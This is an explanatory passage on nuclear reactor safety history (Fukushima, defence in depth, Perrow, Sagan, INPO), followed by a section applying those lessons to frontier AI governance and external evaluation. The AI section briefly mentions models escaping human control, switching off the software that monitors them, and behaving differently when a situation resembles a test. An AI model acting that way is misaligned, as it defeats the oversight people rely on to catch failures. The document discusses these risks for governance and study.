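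A fixed list has advantages, because a manufacturer can't design a plant for every accident anyone might imagine. Framatome, the French reactor builder, made this argument in 1975 when government experts proposed studying accidents beyond the design basis. The company feared that designing for such accidents would gradually become a requirement, and it wanted the requirements set at the start. But the list also limited what people studied. Goumri found that before Three Mile Island the French utility, EDF, refused to support research on how fuel behaves in accidents beyond the design basis. Planned tests in a new research reactor therefore stopped at 1,205 degrees Celsius, the American limit for the fuel's metal tubes, and would not have shown what happens when a core melts.

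For natural hazards, designers in the 1960s usually started with the largest earthquake on record in the region. They increased its size and assumed it would strike at the point nearest the plant, because a few centuries of records may not include the worst case. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the designers of Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima did not add this margin for tsunamis. They set the design flood at 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. They had no record of a large tsunami from the trench just offshore and took this as support for the low figure. Yet earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck similar coasts in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, shortly before Unit 1 received its construction licence.

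In 2009, TEPCO raised its official tsunami estimate to 6.1 metres and lifted some pump motors in response, while the much higher 2008 result was still under study.

### Defence in depth when the choice is wrong

Defence in depth is meant to protect the public even when designers have missed something. The NRC (2016) quotes a 1957 report by its predecessor, which explained that the destruction of a core would endanger nobody "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The principle later grew to cover procedures and emergency planning as well as physical barriers. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always meant the same thing by the term.

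The most widely used version of defence in depth has five levels, which the IAEA's advisory group set out in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The table compares them with what happened at Fukushima.

| Level | Aim | At Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through careful design and construction | The designers chose a site and layout for a 3.1-metre flood. |
| 2 | Correct abnormal conditions before they become accidents | The running reactors shut down, but the wave then disabled the normal means of cooling them. |
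| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | The wave flooded most of the emergency generators and switchgear. |
| 4 | Limit the damage in a severe accident | Operators lacked power for valves and gauges, and the containments leaked. |
| 5 | Protect the public from a release | The earthquake had damaged roads and other infrastructure across the region. |

The levels are useful only if one can fail without disabling the others. In 1996 the advisory group warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. The 2011 tsunami did both at Fukushima. The group also accepted that some failures have no independent backup. If a reactor vessel burst suddenly, for example, the emergency pumps might be unable to keep the core covered with water, so engineers depend on good steel and regular inspection to prevent a burst.

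Defence in depth worked best at Three Mile Island. The designers had sized the containment for the steam from a broken pipe and had not analysed the combination of failures that melted half the core. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the building and raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch. The containment held because its design pressure, chosen for a pipe break, was roughly twice as high.

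Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable containment, so when the explosion tore the core open, radioactive material went straight into the air. A Western-type containment might have trapped much of it, but designers size such buildings for steam pressure, and it is uncertain whether one would have survived that explosion. The containments at Fukushima were much smaller than the one at Three Mile Island. They were filled with nitrogen, which prevented hydrogen from exploding inside them, but the pressure rose to around or above the design limit, and they leaked.

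Blandford and May conclude that Fukushima had too little defence in depth against tsunamis, but that the philosophy itself did not fail. The IAEA agreed in 2015 that the concept remained valid and that operators needed to apply it better. This is reasonable, since a watertight generator room is itself a layer of defence. But anyone can defend the principle after any accident by saying there should have been another layer or a more independent one. Goumri reports that after Three Mile Island, the head of France's atomic energy commission similarly said that French safety philosophy was not deficient, although the commission's military division said the accident had defeated the concept of a reference accident.

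### Cliff edges

The earthquake and the tsunami at Fukushima both exceeded the plant's design basis, but the tsunami did much more damage. The shaking at five of the six reactors was significantly stronger than the designers had assumed, yet the IAEA found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment from it. Japanese engineers had allowed large safety margins for earthquakes, and steel usually bends before it breaks. Electrical switchgear, however, fails as soon as water reaches it.

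Europe's stress tests were meant to find cliff-edge effects like the one at Fukushima Daiichi. The pumps that carried the plant's heat to the sea stood about 4 metres above sea level, and the main buildings at 10 metres. A wave a little under 10 metres would have wrecked the pumps and seriously endangered the plant, but it would have left the switchgear, the batteries and three air-cooled generators dry. The actual wave was a few metres higher and spared only one of those generators and some of the batteries.

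In a stress test, engineers find this edge by raising the water level in the calculation until something essential fails. They can then try to move the edge, as watertight doors or a generator on the hill behind the plant would have done. The method is useful because nobody has to know how likely the wave is. A utility and its regulator can disagree about whether a flood comes once in a thousand years or once in a hundred thousand, and still agree that one more metre of water would be disastrous and that a better door costs little.

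*Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century* (2011), the NRC task force's review of Fukushima, makes the same point about floods. It found that the agency had been inconsistent about floods caused by upstream dam failures. International standards now also require the search. According to IAEA training slides (2024), the agency revised its safety assessment rules after the accident to include margins against cliff edges and accidents that affect several reactors at one site. But the method works only for hazards that someone has thought of, so an engineer who never considers an upstream dam will not calculate what happens if it breaks.

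### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about how far such foresight can go. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people expected too much of it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He objected to the rule that nobody should try something new without first proving it harmless. He argued that people mostly discover harms by trying things, and that a society that forbids the trial also loses any safety the new technology would have brought. He also argued that people can imagine far more dangers than really exist, so most of the money spent on preventing them all is wasted and can't be used against the dangers that do occur.

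Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood. But he and Elizabeth Nichols argued that extra safety equipment could make a nuclear plant more dangerous by making it more complicated. The NRC came to accept that this was true of the heavy restraints it had required to stop a broken pipe from whipping about. They hindered inspectors looking for cracks and exposed maintenance workers to more radiation. In the 1980s the agency allowed many plants to do without them.

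The nuclear record offers considerable support for Wildavsky's argument. Symptom-based procedures and portable pumps are useful in accidents that nobody has predicted, and the crew at Fukushima Daini saved their plant with improvised cables. The industry also had precursors, or small errors, to learn from before each major accident.

Wildavsky's case for trial and error is weakest where an error is irreversible. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected in 1980 that trial and error makes sense only when errors are small and people can recognise them quickly. Wildavsky's remedy was to take many small, varied steps so that mistakes stay small. Early reactors fit this advice fairly well, since several melted some of their fuel without much harm beyond the site. But the demonstration plants of the early 1960s produced about 200 megawatts of electricity, and by the end of the decade utilities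 were building plants more than four times as large, having ordered each new size with little experience of the previous one.

The industry learned from catastrophe, a way of learning that Häfele had considered unacceptable. It could do so because even Chernobyl left most of the world's reactors, engineers and regulators in place. Resilience requires survivors with the means to recover, and someone has to provide those means in advance, for example by buying portable pumps before an emergency and storing them above flood level.

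### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He had written a paper on Three Mile Island for the Kemeny Commission, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents, however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow looked for two properties in a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. It is tightly coupled when one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually fix a problem in one department before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties,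 so several small failures can combine and cause serious damage before anyone works out what is happening.

Perrow thought better management could not solve this, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Operators facing a puzzling fault need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but a process that leaves no time for discussion requires strict obedience to procedures. Extra safety devices add connections, which create more ways to fail. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

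Three Mile Island fits Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents well, because several manageable faults combined to mislead trained operators. Rasmussen's risk study had also found that combinations of failures were the most likely route to a meltdown. But the sociologist Andrew Hopkins later questioned whether even this accident was unforeseeable, given the similar near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977. Fukushima fits less well. Its events were tightly coupled, but the flooding of a basement by seawater is easy to understand, and TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a wave could reach the buildings.

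Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he did not say how often normal accidents should happen. Three major accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years fit his theory, but one or ten would have fit it too.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took the opposite approach. They observed how some organisations ran dangerous and complicated technology with very few serious failures. Their subjects were air traffic control, two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They pointed out that such organisations can't rely on trial and error, because the first serious error might put an end to their operations.

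The researchers found that these organisations avoided Perrow's dilemma by changing how they worked as conditions changed. A carrier normally follows a strict chain of command, but when aircraft are landing, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, several people check the same information, and officers reward those who report their own mistakes.

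The American nuclear industry provides some evidence for this view. INPO brought the nuclear navy's habits to civilian plants, and unplanned shutdowns fell sharply. David and colleagues found that similar reactors could perform very differently under different owners, which suggests that the technology alone did not determine the results. But the Berkeley group had chosen organisations that already had good records, so it could not show that organisations with the same habits never fail. Carrier crews also land aircraft thousands of times a year and learn from many small mistakes. Reactor operators get similar practice at routine work, but can rehearse a meltdown only on a simulator.

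### Sagan's near misses

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the American military's control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This was a demanding test of Perrow's pessimism because the military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and so should have been as likely as any organisation to be highly reliable.

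Sagan found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm signal also went to other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring error caused it to trigger the take-off signal for fighter aircraft with nuclear weapons. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

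One of Sagan's main objections to the Berkeley group was that backups can create new dangers. The air force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar station, losing contact with both might have looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan later added that people take less care when they think someone else is also checking, and that managers may use the extra protection as a reason to take more risks. The corrosion at Davis-Besse, which both the NRC and INPO missed, may be an example.

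Sagan's other main objection was that organizations often fail to learn from their mistakes. The Berkeley researchers had seen people report mistakes freely, but he found that officers often hid them or described a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked, because careers and budgets were at stake. This account closely fits the behavior of TEPCO, which concealed cracks, and Chubu, which hand-picked earthquake data.

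Sagan conceded that no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and that no accident had started a war, a record the Berkeley group could count as success. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that organisations could eliminate error. The two positions are so close that the same event can support either. In the 1985 near miss at Davis-Besse, for example, Perrow could point to the many faults and La Porte to the operators who restarted the pumps by hand.

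The Onagawa plant survived the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima Daiichi accident, which is evidence against the idea that technology alone decides the outcome. It does not refute Perrow's stronger claim that even a well-run plant will eventually have a serious accident. All three major accidents happened at plants with weaknesses that somebody had already noticed, so none is an example of a disaster without such warnings.

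## Proposals to apply the nuclear model to artificial intelligence

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position to the first reactor engineers. Some of their leaders warn that an advanced system could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can study one. The warnings mainly concern the most capable models, called "frontier" models, which a handful of companies develop, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

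In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager argue that industry bodies could reduce the danger from AI without burdening companies excessively. Companies can contribute expertise and money, and such bodies have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. The paper draws four lessons from each industry and uses them to make five recommendations for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum (the AI companies' own safety body), and two for national regulators. The nuclear evidence, however, is for an industry body backed by a regulator, since INPO had the support of the NRC. At Peach Bottom, the management did not change until the NRC had closed the plant, despite three years of bad reports from INPO.

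In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Many are about weapons and treaties, but a newer group is about safety regulation, including that of power stations. These works recommend that AI developers build a safety culture, report incidents and answer to a single outside body. Some also recommend that developers prove that certain risks are below a limit set in advance. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic".

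Hatz mainly argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a reason to ask whether AI companies have the advantages that allowed the nuclear industry to learn. The industry's first major accident was visible and survivable. Engineers understood the physics well enough to model it, and hundreds of similar reactors produced events that could have led to accidents. Owners came to share the consequences of each other's failures, regulators could close a plant, and designs changed slowly.

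### A first accident that leaves survivors

Three Mile Island did little harm to the public, but it hurt the whole nuclear industry's reputation, which prompted the utilities to create INPO. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would similarly damage the reputation of every AI company.

The first serious AI accident may not be as mild as Three Mile Island. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that if AI companies' own warnings are right, some of the harm would be irreversible and nobody could compensate the victims.

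An AI failure may also be harder to detect. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout, but outsiders have no instrument to detect a fault in a model still under development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. It cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished version to catch it.

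Trout replies that the companies need not wait for an accident, because they can set up their own equivalent of INPO now. They have taken some steps in that direction. But the nuclear precedent is discouraging, since the industry did not act on the near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977. A small AI accident would help only if companies took it more seriously than the nuclear industry took Davis-Besse.

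### Failures that nobody can calculate

Analysts in other countries corrected the first account of Chernobyl by using reactor physics to recalculate the power surge from Soviet figures. AI researchers have no comparable theory. They can read every number inside a model but cannot predict from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". This is a serious problem for the proposal to make developers prove that their risks are below a limit. Even for reactors, decades of operating experience, including recorded pump failures, cannot confirm the lowest calculated core damage frequencies.

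Investigators could not rerun the Chernobyl accident, but after an AI accident they can run a copy of the same model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time. Outsiders would still need the company's records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that developers document their safety measures and tests, because outsiders currently find it hard to verify companies' safety claims. The main weakness of rerunning a model is that models, unlike reactors, can behave differently when a situation resembles a test.

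Precursors should be plentiful because people use each model so many times, but it is hard to know which ones matter. The NRC's analysts score a near miss using a list of the ways a plant can reach core damage, and nobody has such a list for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability, predicts disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes.

The best answer to this objection is to collect reports first and score them later. The NRC's first precursor study relied on reports that plants had filed, mostly before anyone had a method for scoring them. In another paper that Hatz reviews, Ortega suggests that developers should decide in advance which events they will report. They could start with plain descriptions, such as a model switching off the software that monitors it, without estimating probabilities.

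Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, however, so a million uses of it are not independent trials. A single weakness could affect all the copies at once, just as a single tsunami disabled the generators at Fukushima.

### Making rivals share the bill

American reactor owners would share the cost of a very large accident. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. If a company caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. Reactor owners pay the same amount for each reactor, but Friedman would charge riskier AI companies more, using a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue.

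Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals. It would also have a reason to give them its safety tools, which are hard to profit from because others can copy them easily.

One objection is that companies will take more risks if others pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay nothing until the company responsible had run out of money. A company that still feared its rivals were becoming reckless would have more reason to restrain them.

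The history of nuclear liability raises a harder objection to Friedman's scheme. American reactor owners have shared liability since a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, but Trout notes that they did not regulate each other effectively until after Three Mile Island. Trout suggests that the threat of liability was too remote, because owners would pay only after an accident. The amount they would owe was also small at the time. Friedman's scheme would correct the amount, but payment would still come after the harm.

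Trout therefore wants governments to make the leading developers buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer they would own together. The developers would pay premiums in advance, as nuclear utilities pay their mutual insurer, NEIL. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

Researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes companies safer, according to a LawAI post that argues the opposite. Trout accepts that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has identified. But if a single loss could ruin an insurer, it cannot wait for accident statistics and has good reason to inspect its customers beforehand.

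Insurance could not pay for the worst cases. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times as much. Either scheme would therefore be valuable mostly for the precautions it led companies to take.

Competition is a bigger obstacle for AI companies than it was for the utilities, most of which had local monopolies in 1979. An AI company may win customers when a rival has problems, and lose them if it delays a product to make it safer. Thomas reports that Anthropic recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of American antitrust law may also deter companies from working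 together, even when the benefit is clear. Friedman and Thomas both propose writing an antitrust exemption into law.

Even without shared liability, AI companies share a reputation, which Trout thinks gives them a reason to police each other. It can also give them a reason to keep quiet about problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

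### Someone who can stop a release

No American agency has the authority over AI models that the NRC has over reactors. Thomas proposes creating one, along with an industry body that would write most of the rules. This body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers must join and fund, and which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

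Under Thomas's plan, Congress would require every AI company above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would have the final say on rules and penalties. If a model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, the company would have to run further tests before releasing it. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company. The agency could also have the power to step in if the forum did nothing.

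This would give the forum legal powers that INPO has never had. But companies that write their own rules may write weak ones. Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. The agency and the independent directors could also resist them.

These safeguards matter because INPO is least convincing on weaknesses that all its members share. A handful of AI companies racing to release new models may all want shorter tests. Nguyen and colleagues go further than Thomas by proposing that no industry money fund the standards that define "safe". Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment.

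On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Under his plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the models in the United States. They add that on 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

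Some critics argue that a regulator cannot control software as it controls a power station. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that training a frontier model requires very expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. If current trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large reactors, and a regulator could hardly overlook a site that size. This argument applies only until training ends, because nobody can reliably shut down a model once a company has published it or a thief has copied it. Hatz notes that this danger has no direct nuclear parallel.

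Reactors also change slowly enough for rules to keep up. Many plants run for more than 40 years, so a lesson from 1979 could still be useful in 2011, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Thomas would let the forum make minor changes to its rules immediately, subject to later reversal by the agency, and complete larger ones within months. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model. The nuclear record supports this, since general methods such as symptom-based procedures have stayed useful for decades. Software can also be corrected faster, because a company can fix a model on its own servers for every user at once, while utilities needed years to refit their control rooms.

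### Who looks inside the companies now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to the models' security and dangerous capabilities. This sharing resembles INPO's exchange of operating experience, but the forum does not inspect or grade its members. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any. Trout thinks the forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

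The forum prefers that companies share near misses voluntarily and be required to report only more serious incidents. It argues that broad reporting duties would bury important reports among trivial ones and make companies less open with each other. INPO made a similar argument about candour. But American nuclear plants must report many harmless events, and the NRC's inspectors still have to find many precursors themselves. A voluntary system without inspectors would probably miss more.

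California already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, under a law that took effect in January 2026. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot who once reported straying into restricted airspace compares the emerging system for reporting AI incidents with aviation's confidential one. The article argues that confidential reports also have to produce lessons for the public.

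Outside evaluators have recently gained much more access to AI companies. In February and March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran a pilot study of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge.

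Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the evaluators publish.

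A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors, whose work is narrower. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine OpenAI's controls. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the investigations because nobody forced OpenAI to allow them.

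The table compares these arrangements with INPO's.

| | INPO at a nuclear plant | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Employees of a non-profit evaluator | Staff of four outside organisations |
| Access | Broad, during regular visits | Continuing and similar to an employee's | Agreed subjects |
| Who sees the findings | The company and the insurer NEIL, while other members see the grade | The public, after any redactions | The public, after any redactions or delay |
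| Outside pressure to improve | Other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | Mainly publicity | Mainly publicity |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time. The last objection is the most serious, because an AI company that dismissed its evaluators would mainly suffer embarrassment.

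The main reply to Gyges is that METR can tell the public about the limits on its work. Its first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and disclosed the redactions. Readers therefore know that they cannot fully check the conclusions, which is more than the public learns from INPO or WANO.

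None of these evaluators comes from a competing AI company. This avoids one of INPO's conflicts of interest, because METR's staff do not have to worry that Anthropic will later inspect them. But it also loses one of the main benefits of peer review, because METR's staff have no frontier model to improve with what they learn, and confidentiality limits what they can share with other companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to reviewing each other in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, explained that no single research team could think of every useful test. But the companies tested the models from outside and did not watch each other's staff at work. An engineer from another utility could watch a nuclear plant's staff without threatening the plant's sales. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model might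 learn how to build a better competing product, which is probably why neither company has offered the other such a visit.
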